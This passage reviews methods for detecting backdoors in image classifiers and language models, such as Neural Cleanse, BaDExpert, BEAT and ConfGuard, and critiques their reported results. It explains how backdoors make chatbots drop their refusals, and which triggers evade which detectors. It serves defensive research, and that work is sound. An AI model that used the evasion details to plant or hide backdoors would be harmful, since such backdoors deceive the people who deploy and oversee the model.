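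The experiments used C&W to make adversarial examples and BadNets-style training to create the backdoors. The triggers were white squares on digits and traffic signs, and either a coloured square or a watermark on photographs of celebrities. Jin and colleagues counted label changes for 500 inputs of each kind at different noise levels. Weak noise mostly changed the labels of adversarial examples, and strong noise changed the labels of most clean inputs. The labels of backdoored inputs took the most noise to change.

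They also tested three methods that examine hidden-layer activity without altering anything: the density score of Feinman and colleagues, activation space, and local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). Activation space predicts a label from each layer in turn and looks for unusual switches between layers. LID estimates how quickly the number of clean neighbours grows with distance from the input. The table shows the AUROC for all four methods.

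| Model | Malicious input | Weight noise | Activation space | Density | LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | C&W | 0.976 | 0.999 | 0.855 | 0.925 |
| MNIST | White square | 0.927 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.967 |
| GTSRB | C&W | 0.939 | 0.850 | 0.795 | 0.907 |
| GTSRB | White square | 0.818 | 0.963 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| Faces, watermark model | C&W | 0.849 | 0.945 | 0.780 | 0.851 |
| Faces, watermark model | Watermark | 0.808 | 0.957 | 0.709 | 0.759 |
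| Faces, square model | C&W | 0.925 | 0.945 | 0.808 | 0.829 |
| Faces, square model | Coloured square | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.996 | 0.877 |

Weight noise detected adversarial examples better than density did in all four models, but density was better on backdoored inputs in three of them. This is probably because C&W examples stop close to the boundary, while a patch produces hidden activity quite unlike that of real members of the target class. A backdoored input can be both very stable and very unusual, and for these triggers the unusual activity was usually the better clue. One advantage of weight noise is that its two levels separate the two kinds of attack, which Jin and colleagues found hard to tell apart by their activity.

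Weight noise was also the slowest method. It took 230 to 437 milliseconds per input, compared with 1.5 to 8 for an ordinary prediction and 3 to 41 for the density score.

The noise levels are hard to choose. Jin and colleagues found the best settings by experiment, and these varied between models. A defender with only clean inputs can check that strong noise changes most of their labels, but cannot check that backdoored inputs keep theirs. Some backdoored inputs also change labels, and Jin and colleagues attribute the lower detection rate for backdoors to these inputs, which they say lie closer to the decision boundary.

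A later version of the work, *Can We Mitigate Backdoor Attack Using Adversarial Detection Methods?*, adds harder attacks. Against the input-aware backdoor, the AUROC for weight noise was 0.957 on MNIST and 0.882 on traffic signs, but only 0.658 on faces. The AUROC for LID was at least 0.90 on all three datasets.

The same work found that several methods for catching adversarial examples by altering the input fail on triggers. A median filter, one of the filters in feature squeezing, left the triggers working and barely changed the network's confidence. In the region-based vote, most noisy copies of a backdoored image still got the attacker's label.

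Dropout, used in place of weight noise, separated backdoored from clean inputs on traffic signs and faces, but not on MNIST. Jin and colleagues suggest that only a few neurons carry the backdoor in the small MNIST network, so switching off neurons at random disables the backdoor as easily as it disrupts an ordinary prediction.

### Measuring how far dropout shifts a prediction

In *PSBD*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran into a similar problem on a larger network. To find poisoned images in a training set, their defender trains a model on the suspicious data and then tests each training image. They first measured the standard deviation of the confidence across dropout runs. Under BadNets it was clearly lower for poisoned images than for clean ones, but under WaNet it was sometimes as high or higher for poisoned images. Tripling the pixel values before measuring, as SCALE-UP does, narrowed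 the difference for WaNet further.

One likely reason is that a standard deviation compares the dropout runs only with one another. Suppose a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.95 on a clean image, and three dropout runs give it 0.04, 0.05 and 0.06. The standard deviation is only about 0.01, even though dropout has lowered the probability from 0.95 to about 0.05.

PSBD instead compares the runs with the prediction made without dropout. If $c$ is the class that the full network predicts, and $F_1,\dots,F_k$ are the networks with dropout, the score is

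$$\text{PSU}(x)=F(x)_c-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}F_i(x)_c$$

For the cat image, the score is $0.95-0.05=0.90$. A low score is suspicious.

Counting label changes would also catch the cat image, but it would miss drops in confidence that don't change the label. Some clean images have sharp drops of this kind under dropout. If one image's confidence drops from 0.99 to 0.55 and another's from 0.99 to 0.97, their scores are 0.44 and 0.02, even though neither changes class. With three dropout runs, a count of label changes can also take only four values, so a defender has few thresholds to choose from.

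The score still depends on the starting confidence. A clean image that starts at 0.30 can't lose more than 0.30, so an uncertain clean image can look as stable as a poisoned one.

The dropout rate matters as much as the noise level does in other tests. At a suitable rate, dropout changed the labels of about 80% of clean CIFAR-10 images but almost none of the BadNets or WaNet images. To find that rate without knowing which images are poisoned, the defender first looks for rates that change the labels of about 80% of a separate clean set, then picks the one at which the suspicious training set differs most from the clean set.

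Almost all the clean images that changed class moved into the attacker's target class. Li and colleagues call the cause "neuron bias". In their account, training on the trigger creates strong paths to the target class, and these paths dominate once dropout removes the details that identify a clean image. According to IBD-PSC's theorem, multiplying a model's parameters should have a similar effect. On Tiny ImageNet, though, most of the images that changed class moved into classes other than the target.

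The table compares average true positive rates across seven attacks, with false positive rates in brackets.

| Dataset | PSBD | STRIP | SCALE-UP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.4% (13.6%) | 68.9% (10.7%) | 89.9% (24.4%) |
| GTSRB | 95.5% (19.2%) | 61.4% (9.9%) | 45.4% (33.8%) |
| Tiny ImageNet | 92.9% (12.1%) | 53.8% (9.5%) | 72.2% (25.1%) |

PSBD's advantage was largest on WaNet. On CIFAR-10, it caught every WaNet image, while STRIP caught 5%. But at its average rates, PSBD would also discard about 6,100 clean images from a CIFAR-10 training set of 50,000 images, 5,000 of them poisoned. That may be acceptable when cleaning a dataset, but it would be far too many false alarms for a service answering live queries.

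Neuron bias could explain some of these errors, because clean images of the target class should keep their label and so look poisoned. These images make up about a tenth of the clean images in CIFAR-10.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that PSBD has little theory behind it, and they leave tests on vision transformers to future work.

### Comparing two retrained models

Weight noise and dropout damage a network at random. *BaDExpert* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2023) instead retrains the network to produce one copy that keeps mainly the backdoor and another that keeps mainly the ordinary behaviour. Its detector checks live inputs, and the defender doesn't need the original training data.

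To make the first copy, called the backdoor expert, the defender briefly trains the suspicious model on clean images with deliberately wrong labels. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the defender used 2,000 images, moved each label to the next class and trained for one pass at a low learning rate of 0.0001. Clean accuracy fell by about 50 percentage points, while the attack success rate hardly changed. A learning rate ten times higher erased both clean accuracy and attack success. To make the second copy, the defender weakens the backdoor by training the model on the same images with correct labels, starting at a much higher learning rate.

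The simplest rule would flag an input if the backdoor expert gives it the same label as the original model. This rule would wrongly flag clean images that the expert still classifies correctly, so it would work only if the expert had forgotten everything except the backdoor. A model that starts with 94% accuracy and loses 50 points still classifies about 44% of clean images correctly, so the rule would flag more than two in five of them.

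Confidence solves much of this problem. If $y$ is the original model's prediction, $B$ the backdoor expert and $M'$ the copy with the weakened backdoor, the basic score is

$$r(x)=\frac{M'(x)_y}{B(x)_y}$$

A low ratio is suspicious. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Input | Original label | Expert's confidence | Second copy's confidence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cat | Cat | 0.45 | 0.90 | 2.0 |
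| Cat with trigger | Dog | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

If 0.45 is the expert's highest probability for the clean cat, the expert agrees with the original label in both cases, but the ratio still differs between the two inputs by a factor of 40. Xie and colleagues justify using the ratio with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, by which a likelihood ratio gives the best possible test between two hypotheses. Their argument requires both models' confidences to be accurate probabilities. They can't guarantee this, so they use a modified score fitted to the confidences they observed.

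For Blended on CIFAR-10, the expert's confidence alone gave an AUROC of 0.968, the second copy's gave 0.964, and the two together gave 0.992. BaDExpert averaged 0.990 across 12 attacks, compared with 0.702 for STRIP and 0.835 for SCALE-UP in the same tests. Against WaNet, BaDExpert scored 0.997, STRIP 0.498 and SCALE-UP 0.663. At a 1% false positive rate, BaDExpert cut the average attack success rate from 97.2% to 5.1%. It also worked on ImageNet, with an AUROC of at least 0.999 on two convolutional networks and a vision transformer.

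BaDExpert depends more on clean data than the other two detectors. The table shows the AUROC of each against Blended on CIFAR-10 when all three had the same number of clean images.

| Clean images | BaDExpert | SCALE-UP | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.729 | 0.798 | 0.425 |
| 200 | 0.912 | 0.799 | 0.444 |
| 400 | 0.951 | 0.799 | 0.443 |
| 2,000 | 0.992 | 0.800 | 0.446 |

BaDExpert also depends on the backdoor being separable from the ordinary behaviour. Xie and colleagues tested triggers optimised to activate the original model but not the expert. For patch-like triggers, the AUROC averaged 0.870 over eight settings, but in one setting it fell to 0.572, with an attack success rate of 94.5%. For blended triggers it fell as low as 0.364, with an attack success rate of 96.7%.

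## Can a robustness score show that a whole model is backdoored?

A backdoor can change how easy it is to attack a model on clean images. Several detectors use this change to score the whole model before deployment, without any images that carry the trigger. Their true and false positive rates are calculated over models instead of inputs.

### Why a stable trigger leaves clean images exposed

If a white 4-by-4 square in the corner of an MNIST digit is a trigger that makes the model classify every digit as a 7, adding it changes at most 16 pixels. Every clean digit from another class is therefore within an $L_0$ distance of 16 of the decision boundary. *Cassandra* (Zhang, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) makes this argument and adds that the boundary can be even closer.

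The more pixel changes a backdoored image withstands, the less of the trigger an attacker needs. If a digit with the 16-pixel square is still classified as a 7 after a change to any 10 pixels, an attacker can restore 10 of the square's pixels to their original values and still get a 7 from an image that differs from the clean digit in only 6 pixels.

This doesn't make every kind of attack easier. Turning a 16-pixel square from black to white is an $L_2$ change of 4, but the C&W attack needed only about half that against He and colleagues' ordinary MNIST network. In $L_\infty$ the square has size 1, the largest possible, so the argument gives no useful limit for attacks that change every pixel slightly. The backdoored model is unusual because one small pattern sends every image to the same class.

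### Finding the smallest trigger for each class

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, look for that pattern directly. For each class $t$, they search for a mask $m$ and a pattern $\Delta$ that send clean images of the other classes to $t$ while covering as little of the picture as possible:

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \sum_x \ell\big(t,\,f((1-m)\odot x+m\odot\Delta)\big)+\lambda\|m\|_1$$

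Here $\ell$ is the classification loss. The mask values range from 0 to 1, so $\|m\|_1$ is roughly the number of pixels the pattern replaces. The search adjusts $\lambda$ as it runs so that the pattern converts more than 99% of the images.

If $n_t$ is the mask size for class $t$ and $\tilde n$ is the median over all classes, the anomaly index is

$$A_t=\frac{\tilde n-n_t}{1.4826\times\text{median}_i\,|n_i-\tilde n|}$$

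The constant makes the denominator equal the standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. An index above 2 marks the class as a backdoor target. For example, if five classes have mask sizes of 16, 60, 64, 70 and 75, the median is 64 and the median deviation is 6. The smallest mask is 48 below the median, so its index is $48/8.9=5.4$.

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. All six had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts all stayed below 2. The method was less precise at identifying the target class. In a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, it marked 23 untargeted classes as well as the target.

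The recovered patterns were smaller than the real triggers. On MNIST, the mask size was 12 instead of 16. In two face models whose triggers the attacker had designed to excite particular neurons, the mask sizes were 311 and 574, compared with about 3,500 for the original triggers. These masks also appeared in a different part of the picture. The search looks for the smallest pattern that makes the model output the target class, and that pattern need not be the attacker's trigger.

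### When no class stands out

The outlier test can miss a backdoor if the trigger is large. On 32-by-32-pixel traffic signs, Neural Cleanse failed when the white square used as the trigger was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, or 19% of the image. The limit was 18% for digits and 39% for the 1,283 faces, where converting images to a class without a backdoor took a larger mask.

Detection is also harder when a model has several target classes, because small masks are then no longer unusual. With 43 kinds of traffic sign, it became very difficult once more than 8 classes were targets. The search still found a smaller mask for every target class than for any other class. Finding a trigger that works only on one source class takes a separate search for each pair of source and target classes, which means 1,806 searches for the traffic signs instead of 43.

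A class that no attacker has targeted can also look like a target. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, point out that some classes have such distinctive features that a detector's search reaches them easily in any model, while a backdoor trained on few poisoned images may leave only a weak signal. Their method penalises the search when it uses the features that normally identify a class.

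For example, suppose a linear classifier with three features has weights $(5,0,0)$ for an innocent class and $(0,3,2)$ for the target, and only the trigger activates the last feature. An input of length 1 can score at most 5 for the innocent class and 3.6 for the target, so the wrong class looks suspicious. If the search can't use each class's ordinary features, the highest scores become 0 and 2. In a real network, the defender can separate ordinary features from the trigger's only approximately, and needs some clean images of every class to estimate the ordinary ones. Yang and colleagues report that excluding these features improved several detectors, including Neural Cleanse.

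### Measuring sensitivity to ordinary attacks

Cassandra doesn't search class by class. It computes universal adversarial perturbations, single patterns that change the labels of many images, and divides the size of each by the share $\eta$ of images it fools:

$$\gamma=\frac{\|\delta\|_1}{\eta}$$

If a pattern of size 300 fools a model on 60% of images, the model's attack difficulty is 500. If a pattern of size 320 fools a second model on 80% of images, that model's attack difficulty is 400, so it is easier to attack even though its pattern is larger. Zhang and colleagues expect backdoored models to have lower attack difficulty.

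A classifier combines this number with the output of a second network, which analyzes what the perturbation looks like. Perturbations for backdoored models often contain local patterns that resemble a trigger. The classifier must be trained on many models already known to be clean or backdoored. When the test models had architectures missing from that training set, accuracy fell by 6% to 15% on average across five collections of models.

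Fares and Nandakumar (2024), in *Attack To Defend*, avoid this training. They train one reference model on a small clean dataset, use PGD to make adversarial examples that nearly always fool it, and then show those examples to the suspicious model. The score is the relative loss of accuracy:

$$S=\frac{A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{adv}}}{A_{\text{clean}}}$$

A model whose accuracy falls from 90% to 27% scores 0.70. Thresholds between 0.6 and 0.7 usually worked. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 models that each detector classified correctly. Some of the 50% results come from a detector calling every model clean.

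| Backdoor | Attack To Defend | Cassandra | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.0 | 91 | 74 |
| Blended | 86.6 | 85 | 66 |
| WaNet | 100 | 57.5 | 70 |
| Input-aware | 95 | 62 | 70 |
| Label-Consistent | 95 | 85 | 50 |
| SIG | 100 | 60 | 90 |
| ISSBA | 100 | 55 | 50 |

These results are probably optimistic. Fares and Nandakumar chose the threshold that gave the fewest false positives, which a defender with one suspicious model can't do. For WaNet they also report a true positive rate of 100%, no false positives and an AUROC of 0.969. Perfect separation would give an AUROC of 1, so the three figures can't all come from the same set of scores.

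Their PGD attacks limit the $L_\infty$ size of the change, so the 16-pixel argument doesn't explain why the method works. As evidence, they report that the neurons a trigger affects most overlap with those an adversarial attack affects most, and that the overlap is greater in backdoored models. How often an attack uses the backdoor seems to depend on the trigger. Karayalçin and colleagues' PGD attacks often found a subtle colour trigger but almost never found the Blended trigger. Attack To Defend's weakest result in the table is also on Blended.

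### Adversarially trained models and unfamiliar images

A score based on fragility could miss a backdoored model trained to resist adversarial examples. Fares and Nandakumar tried to build one by adding adversarial examples to the training objective, but the attack success rate dropped substantially. They concluded that an attacker can't combine an effective backdoor with resistance to adversarial examples. Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples*, treated such models as a realistic threat and found that most existing detectors did worse on them.

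A method called TRODO starts from images unlike the training data, such as heavily distorted photographs. A ten-class model should give these a confidence of around 0.1. TRODO uses PGD to raise the confidence and averages the increase across images. It sets the size of the perturbation so that a known clean model reaches about 0.5. If the suspicious model reaches 0.9, its score is 0.8, compared with 0.4 for the clean model. Starting from unfamiliar images should still expose the backdoor in an adversarially trained model, because adversarial training protects only familiar images.

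The table gives average accuracy over five datasets. MM-BD measures how far the score for one class can rise above all the others, and UMD allows for backdoors with several targets.

| Detector | One target | One target, adversarially trained | All-to-all | All-to-all, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 55.0% | 49.4% | 23.1% | 17.7% |
| MM-BD | 79.3% | 62.1% | 48.7% | 37.2% |
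| UMD | 75.4% | 58.0% | 76.1% | 57.7% |
| TRODO, no training data | 79.4% | 77.0% | 79.2% | 78.8% |
| TRODO | 90.7% | 87.3% | 87.5% | 86.1% |

TRODO loses only a few points of accuracy on adversarially trained models, while UMD loses about 18. The Neural Cleanse figures look too low. Half the models were clean, so an accuracy of 23.1% means Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged more than half of the clean ones, though it flagged no clean models in its own paper. On models from TrojAI, a US government research programme, TRODO was 77% to 86% accurate in five early rounds but only 61.3% in Round 11.

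Mirzaei and colleagues also prove that, in a linear model and a simplified two-layer network, sensitivity to small perturbations grows at least in proportion to the trigger's length and the ratio of poisoned to clean images. Large triggers should therefore make backdoors easier for TRODO to detect, even though they defeat Neural Cleanse. This is because the theorem concerns how steeply the output changes, while Neural Cleanse measures how large a pattern has to be to change the prediction.

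Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Model X-ray*, also examine unfamiliar inputs, but without attacking them. They draw a plane through three clean images, extend it well beyond them, and have the model label a grid of 10,000 points on it. In a clean model, the classes of the three images cover much of the plane. In a backdoored model, those areas usually shrink and the target class spreads, sometimes to 80% or 90% of the plane. Li and colleagues saw a similar shift towards the target class when they applied dropout.

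One score is the share of the plane that the three images' classes cover. The other is the Rényi entropy of the shares $p_m$ of all classes:

$$H=-\frac{1}{9}\ln\sum_m p_m^{10}$$

Ten classes with equal areas give 2.30, while a single class covering 80% of the plane gives about 0.25. The area score had an average AUROC of 0.892 on CIFAR-10, 0.978 on traffic signs, 0.980 on CIFAR-100 and 0.944 on a vision transformer. Neural Cleanse averaged between 0.768 and 0.890 on the same models. MM-BD had an AUROC of 0.207 on the transformer, far below chance.

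With ten target classes on CIFAR-10, the entropy score fell to 0.423 because the targets divide the plane among themselves. The area score did better, at 0.746. Blended can evade the entropy score, and WaNet reverses the area score by making the three images' classes cover more of the plane than they do in a clean model. Su and colleagues suggest that WaNet makes clean images more robust.

### What a certified detector guarantees

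In *CBD*, Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023) can predict which backdoors their detector will catch. They take one clean image per class, make many copies of each with random Gaussian noise, and record how often the model assigns each label. They then average each label's share across the images, and the highest average is the model's score. Suppose a model has four classes, and noise sends 40% of the copies of each non-target image to the target class. If the target's own image always keeps its label, the score is $(3\times0.4+1)/4=0.55$. Without a backdoor, it would usually be closer to 0.25.

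To set the threshold $s$, the defender trains a number of clean "shadow" models and computes their scores. Let $\Delta$ be the largest $L_2$ change the trigger makes to any of the test images, and $\pi$ the lowest share of noisy backdoored copies that keep the target label. For noise of size $\sigma$, CBD is certain to flag the model if

$$\Delta<\sigma\left[\Phi^{-1}(\pi)-\Phi^{-1}(s)\right]$$

With $\sigma=1$ and $s=0.4$, a trigger that survives noise 98% of the time is certain to be detected if its length is at most 2.3. If it survives only 70% of the time, the limit falls to 0.78. This is another form of the 16-pixel argument, because a trigger that is both small and stable must bring the target class close to clean images.

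Xiang and colleagues tested 50 random triggers per dataset, each no longer than 0.75.

| Dataset | Detected | Guaranteed | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| House numbers | 100% | 84% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98% | 98% | 6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 72% | 40% | 10% |

Ordinary patches are longer, so the guarantee covers few of them. In its strictest setting, CBD caught 75% of BadNets models on traffic signs, but the theorem guaranteed detection of only 5%. A model that passes could still contain a large or fragile trigger. The theorem also excludes backdoors with several triggers or targets, and CBD can't detect WaNet. Xiang and colleagues reply that WaNet is easy to disable by taking a vote over the model's predictions on noisy copies of each input.

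The false positive rate also has a bound if fully trained clean models score no higher than the shadow models, which have less training data. With many shadow models, the bound approaches 5%. The defender can catch more backdoors by discarding the highest 20% of shadow scores as outliers, but this raises the bound to 24%.

### Access, cost and newer comparisons

The practical requirements differ as much as the detection rates. The times come from different hardware and models.

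| Method | Access to the model | Clean data | Time per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Weights | Labelled images | 4 minutes for CIFAR-10, 41 for CIFAR-100 |
| Cassandra | Weights | 500 images, or none | 15 to 25 seconds on small models |
| Attack To Defend | Labels | 2% of the training set | Not reported |
| TRODO | Weights | A small set, or none | 2 to 3 minutes on early TrojAI rounds |
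| Model X-ray | Labels | 60 images | 37 seconds for CIFAR-10 |
| CBD | Labels and architecture | 5,000 to 10,000 images in the main tests | Not reported |

*Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest recent result. Its detector looks for unusual weights and biases in a network's last layer instead of measuring robustness. A trigger often works only if training strengthens the target class's connections in that layer or raises its bias. On a benchmark with more than 5,000 backdoored models, 12 architectures and 20 kinds of trigger, the detector caught 97.17% of backdoored models, wrongly flagged 0.95% of clean ones, and took about a millisecond per model. Earlier detectors that need no data caught less than 64.08% of backdoored models, and those that need data caught less than 45.33%.

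According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), the programme settled on two ways to find backdoors: analysing a model's weights, and reconstructing the trigger, as Neural Cleanse does.

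## Do these scores carry over to language and image-generating models?

A pixel value can change by 0.01 but a word can't, so detectors for text insert, delete or replace words instead of adding faint noise. The margin is then the smallest number of changes that alters the prediction. A text classifier still has a fixed list of labels with a decision boundary between them, but a chatbot writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Two answers with the same meaning may share hardly any tokens, so a defender must decide which answers count as the same before testing whether a change to the input alters the answer.

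### Inserting a word that lowers confidence

A backdoored text classifier might label any negative review as positive if it contains a meaningless word such as "cf". Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *RAP*, found that such a trigger can override the rest of a text as completely as a patch overrides the rest of an image. The trigger still worked on 99.6% of inputs when they replaced the rest of the review with random words.

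RAP, short for robustness-aware perturbations, inserts a different rare word at the start of each input. The defender trains only that word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the network. If $p(x)$ is the network's confidence in the class the attacker probably wants, and $w$ is the inserted word, the drop in confidence is $d(x)=p(x)-p(x+w)$. Training on clean inputs from that class minimises the average of

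$$\lambda\,[c_{\text{low}}-d(x)]_+ + [d(x)-c_{\text{up}}]_+$$

where $[\cdot]_+$ turns negative numbers into zero and $\lambda$ weights the first term. The loss is zero when confidence drops by an amount between the two limits. The lower limit makes clean inputs react to the word. The upper limit stops the word from becoming so disruptive that it would affect backdoored inputs too.

To get a 1% false positive rate, the defender sets the threshold so that only 1% of clean inputs show a smaller drop. A clean review might fall from 0.95 to 0.78, while a backdoored one falls from 0.99 to 0.98 and gets flagged. The defender has to guess the attacker's target class, such as "not spam", or repeat the procedure for every class.

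Yang and colleagues compared RAP with STRIP and with ONION, which deletes words whose removal makes the text more natural, as measured by a separate language model. The table shows the share of backdoored inputs that each method missed on BERT, a widely used text model, with thresholds set for a false positive rate of 1%.

| Dataset | Word trigger: STRIP | ONION | RAP | Sentence trigger: STRIP | ONION | RAP |
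|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 3.9% | 7.7% | 0.2% | 27.8% | 99.2% | 1.4% |
| Yelp reviews | 31.4% | 3.5% | 0% | 31.0% | 99.5% | 0.1% |
| Amazon reviews | 5.1% | 4.8% | 0% | 1.4% | 100% | 0% |
| Twitter, offensive posts | 10.8% | 52.2% | 0% | 29.9% | 93.6% | 0% |
| Jigsaw, offensive comments | 72.8% | 27.7% | 0% | 82.8% | 98.7% | 0.1% |

RAP's worst result was a miss rate of 9.7% on Jigsaw, against an attack that changes only the trigger word's embedding. ONION fails on sentence triggers because a natural sentence doesn't look out of place. STRIP sometimes removes the trigger because it replaces words, while RAP only adds a word and leaves the trigger intact. RAP also needs just two predictions per input, though the defender must be able to edit the model's embeddings.

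The expected difference in stability between clean and backdoored inputs therefore also appears in text classifiers. However, RAP measures how far confidence falls in one direction that the defender has chosen and trained, not the distance to the nearest boundary. Yang and colleagues also prove that a suitable word exists if a small enough change can lower the confidence of every clean input. They treat the inserted word as a small vector added to the input, which is only an approximation because a new word also shifts the position of all the others.

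### Replacing most of the words

*Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (Gao, Kim and colleagues, 2019) presents STRIP-ViTA, which adapts STRIP's blending and entropy score to text and audio. For text, it makes 100 copies of the input and replaces 70% of the words in each with distinctive words from other texts. For audio, it adds another recording to the input, much as STRIP overlays images.

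With only two classes, replacing words in a clean input with words from a text of the same class may leave its label unchanged. For film reviews, the defender therefore takes the replacement words from reviews of the opposite class. This cut the miss rate from 10.3% to 2.05% at a 3% false positive rate. The table shows the miss rates for all the main tests.

| Task and network | Missed at 3% false positives | Missed at 1% false positives |
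|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, recurrent | 2.05% | 7.10% |
| Consumer complaints, recurrent | 3.50% | 19.6% |
| Consumer complaints, convolutional | 0.15% | 6.10% |
| Spoken digits, 1D convolutional | 3.55% | 5.35% |
| Spoken digits, 2D convolutional | 5.45% | 7.75% |

The paper's headline miss rates, at 3% false positives, are 1.1% for text and 3.55% for audio. The text figure matches the average of the best two of the three text results, but the average of all three is 1.9%. The audio figure covers only the better network and leaves out recordings whose trigger failed to fool the model. Including those recordings raises it to 5.3%.

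The triggers also made detection easier. In the film reviews, the trigger was seven words in a 100-word text. After a random 70% of the words change, at least one trigger word remains in about 92% of copies. A one-word trigger would remain in only 30%, which helps explain why STRIP did so much worse in the tests of Yang and colleagues. If the backdoor needed two words together, both would remain in about 9% of copies. Whether a text trigger survives depends largely on chance, whereas a blended audio copy still contains a weakened version of the whole trigger.

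### Testing whether a refusal survives

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests. A backdoor can disable these refusals, so that the model answers any harmful request that contains the trigger. The answers differ with every request, so there is no target label that a detector could test for.

*Probe before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead detects triggers by their effect on the model's refusals. Its detector, BEAT, appends the incoming input to a probe, which is a harmful request that the model reliably refuses. The model still refuses if the input has no trigger, but often complies if it has one.

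BEAT samples ten answers to the probe alone, $Y_1,\dots,Y_{10}$, and ten to the probe with the input attached, $Y'_1,\dots,Y'_{10}$. It keeps only the first ten words of each, where a refusal normally appears, and converts them into vectors that represent their meaning. The score is the earth mover's distance, the lowest average distance at which the two sets can be matched:

$$D=\min_{f}\sum_{i,j} f_{ij}\,\text{dist}(Y_i,Y'_j)$$

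The weight $f_{ij}$ is how much of answer $i$ in one set is matched with answer $j$ in the other. Suppose all refusals are identical and are at a distance of 0.9 from any answer that complies. If the model refuses the probe all ten times on its own but complies eight times out of ten once the input is attached, the score is $0.8\times0.9=0.72$. If it still refuses every time, the score is zero.

Yi and colleagues tested BEAT on backdoored versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5-turbo, and on five public Llama-2-7B models backdoored through poisoned human-feedback data. BEAT's average AUROC was above 0.996, and it caught every backdoored prompt at a 5% false positive rate. Each test used only about 100 prompts of each kind, which is too few to show how BEAT would perform at the much lower false positive rates a busy service needs.

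Two older methods alter the input itself, by deleting words or translating it into another language and back, and measure how much the answer changes. Their average AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.96, depending on the dataset and the type of attack. At a 5% false positive rate, they detected 20% to 76% of backdoored prompts on average.

BEAT uses one part of the boundary explanation, that a trigger can move almost any request from "refuse" to "comply". It perturbs a probe by joining the incoming input to it, rather than measuring the input's own margin. This can fail if joining the two texts damages the trigger. When the trigger was a particular sentence structure, the AUROC fell to 0.937, though averaging over three probes raised it to 0.965.

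### Looking for an answer the model has memorised

Some backdoors do have a fixed target, such as a command that downloads and runs a malicious program. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) detects these by tracking the model's confidence as it writes. It raises an alarm when more than ten tokens in a row each have a probability above 0.99.

This works because training repeats the target text. If an attacker poisons 10% of 10,000 examples and trains the model for three passes over the data, the target text appears 3,000 times and each clean example only three times. The model then predicts each word of the target with near certainty, whereas ordinary writing often has several plausible next words.

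The table shows average true positive rates across five triggers, with false positive rates in brackets. SIQA and CommonsenseQA contain questions about everyday reasoning, and UltraChat contains ordinary conversations.

| Model | SIQA | UltraChat | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 99.8% (9.4%) | 99.7% (3.8%) | 97.7% (8.7%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% (1.7%) | 99.3% (5.3%) | 97.0% (7.8%) |
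| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.7% (1.4%) | 98.8% (6.0%) | 94.1% (18.6%) |

The false positive rate reached 27.6% for individual triggers. Wang and colleagues suspect that Qwen had already trained on questions like those in CommonsenseQA, which would make its clean answers unusually confident. Any harmless text a model has memorised, such as a standard software licence, could probably cause a false alarm too.

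ConfGuard adds almost no delay, but it works only if the model produces a long enough fixed text. A target of ten tokens or fewer would normally escape detection, and so might the backdoors that BEAT looks for, whose answers vary with the request. ConfGuard uses no margin or perturbation, but as with image models, training keeps strengthening the response to a trigger. In clean outputs, a long unbroken run of high confidence is rarer than a single confident prediction, but evidently still common enough to cause false alarms.

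Fixed targets also help a defender scan a whole model. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) describes a scanner called BAIT. A language model has far too many possible outputs to search one by one, as Neural Cleanse does with classes, so BAIT looks for the target text instead of the trigger. It starts from each token in the vocabulary and adds tokens to which the model assigns high probability across many harmless prompts. On 153 models, its average AUROC was 0.98, compared with about 0.61 for earlier methods.

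### Removing the prompt

An attacker can get a similar effect without modifying the model, by hiding a trigger and an example of faulty reasoning in the prompt. Someone who runs a service that passes users' questions to a chatbot could do this. Researchers call it an inference-time backdoor.

Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, compare how likely each token of the model's reasoning is with and without the prompt. If $r_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $r_{<t}$ is the reasoning before it, the score for that token is

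$$s_t=\log P(r_t\mid \text{prompt},r_{<t})-\log P(r_t\mid r_{<t})$$

Any useful prompt makes some tokens more likely, so STAR subtracts an allowance of 2 at each step and adds up what remains:

$$g_t=\max(0,\;g_{t-1}+s_t-2)$$

It skips the first ten tokens, where the probabilities are unstable, and raises an alarm when $g_t$ exceeds 8.5. If a token has a probability of 0.9 with the prompt and 0.001 without it, $s_t$ is 6.8 and $g_t$ rises by 4.8, so two such tokens in a row are enough to raise an alarm.

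Park and colleagues tested three attacks on five sets of reasoning problems. On Llama3 8B and Qwen3 8B, STAR's AUROC was at least 0.989 in every case, and it caught at least 98.9% of attacks at a 5% false positive rate. Its results were less consistent on larger models. On Qwen3 32B, its AUROC fell to 0.752 for one attack on a letter-manipulation task, where ONION scored 0.856.

Some of the figures for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model can't be right. For one attack, the paper reports an AUROC of 0.827 and a 99.4% true positive rate at 5% false positives, but that true positive rate would require an AUROC of at least 0.944.

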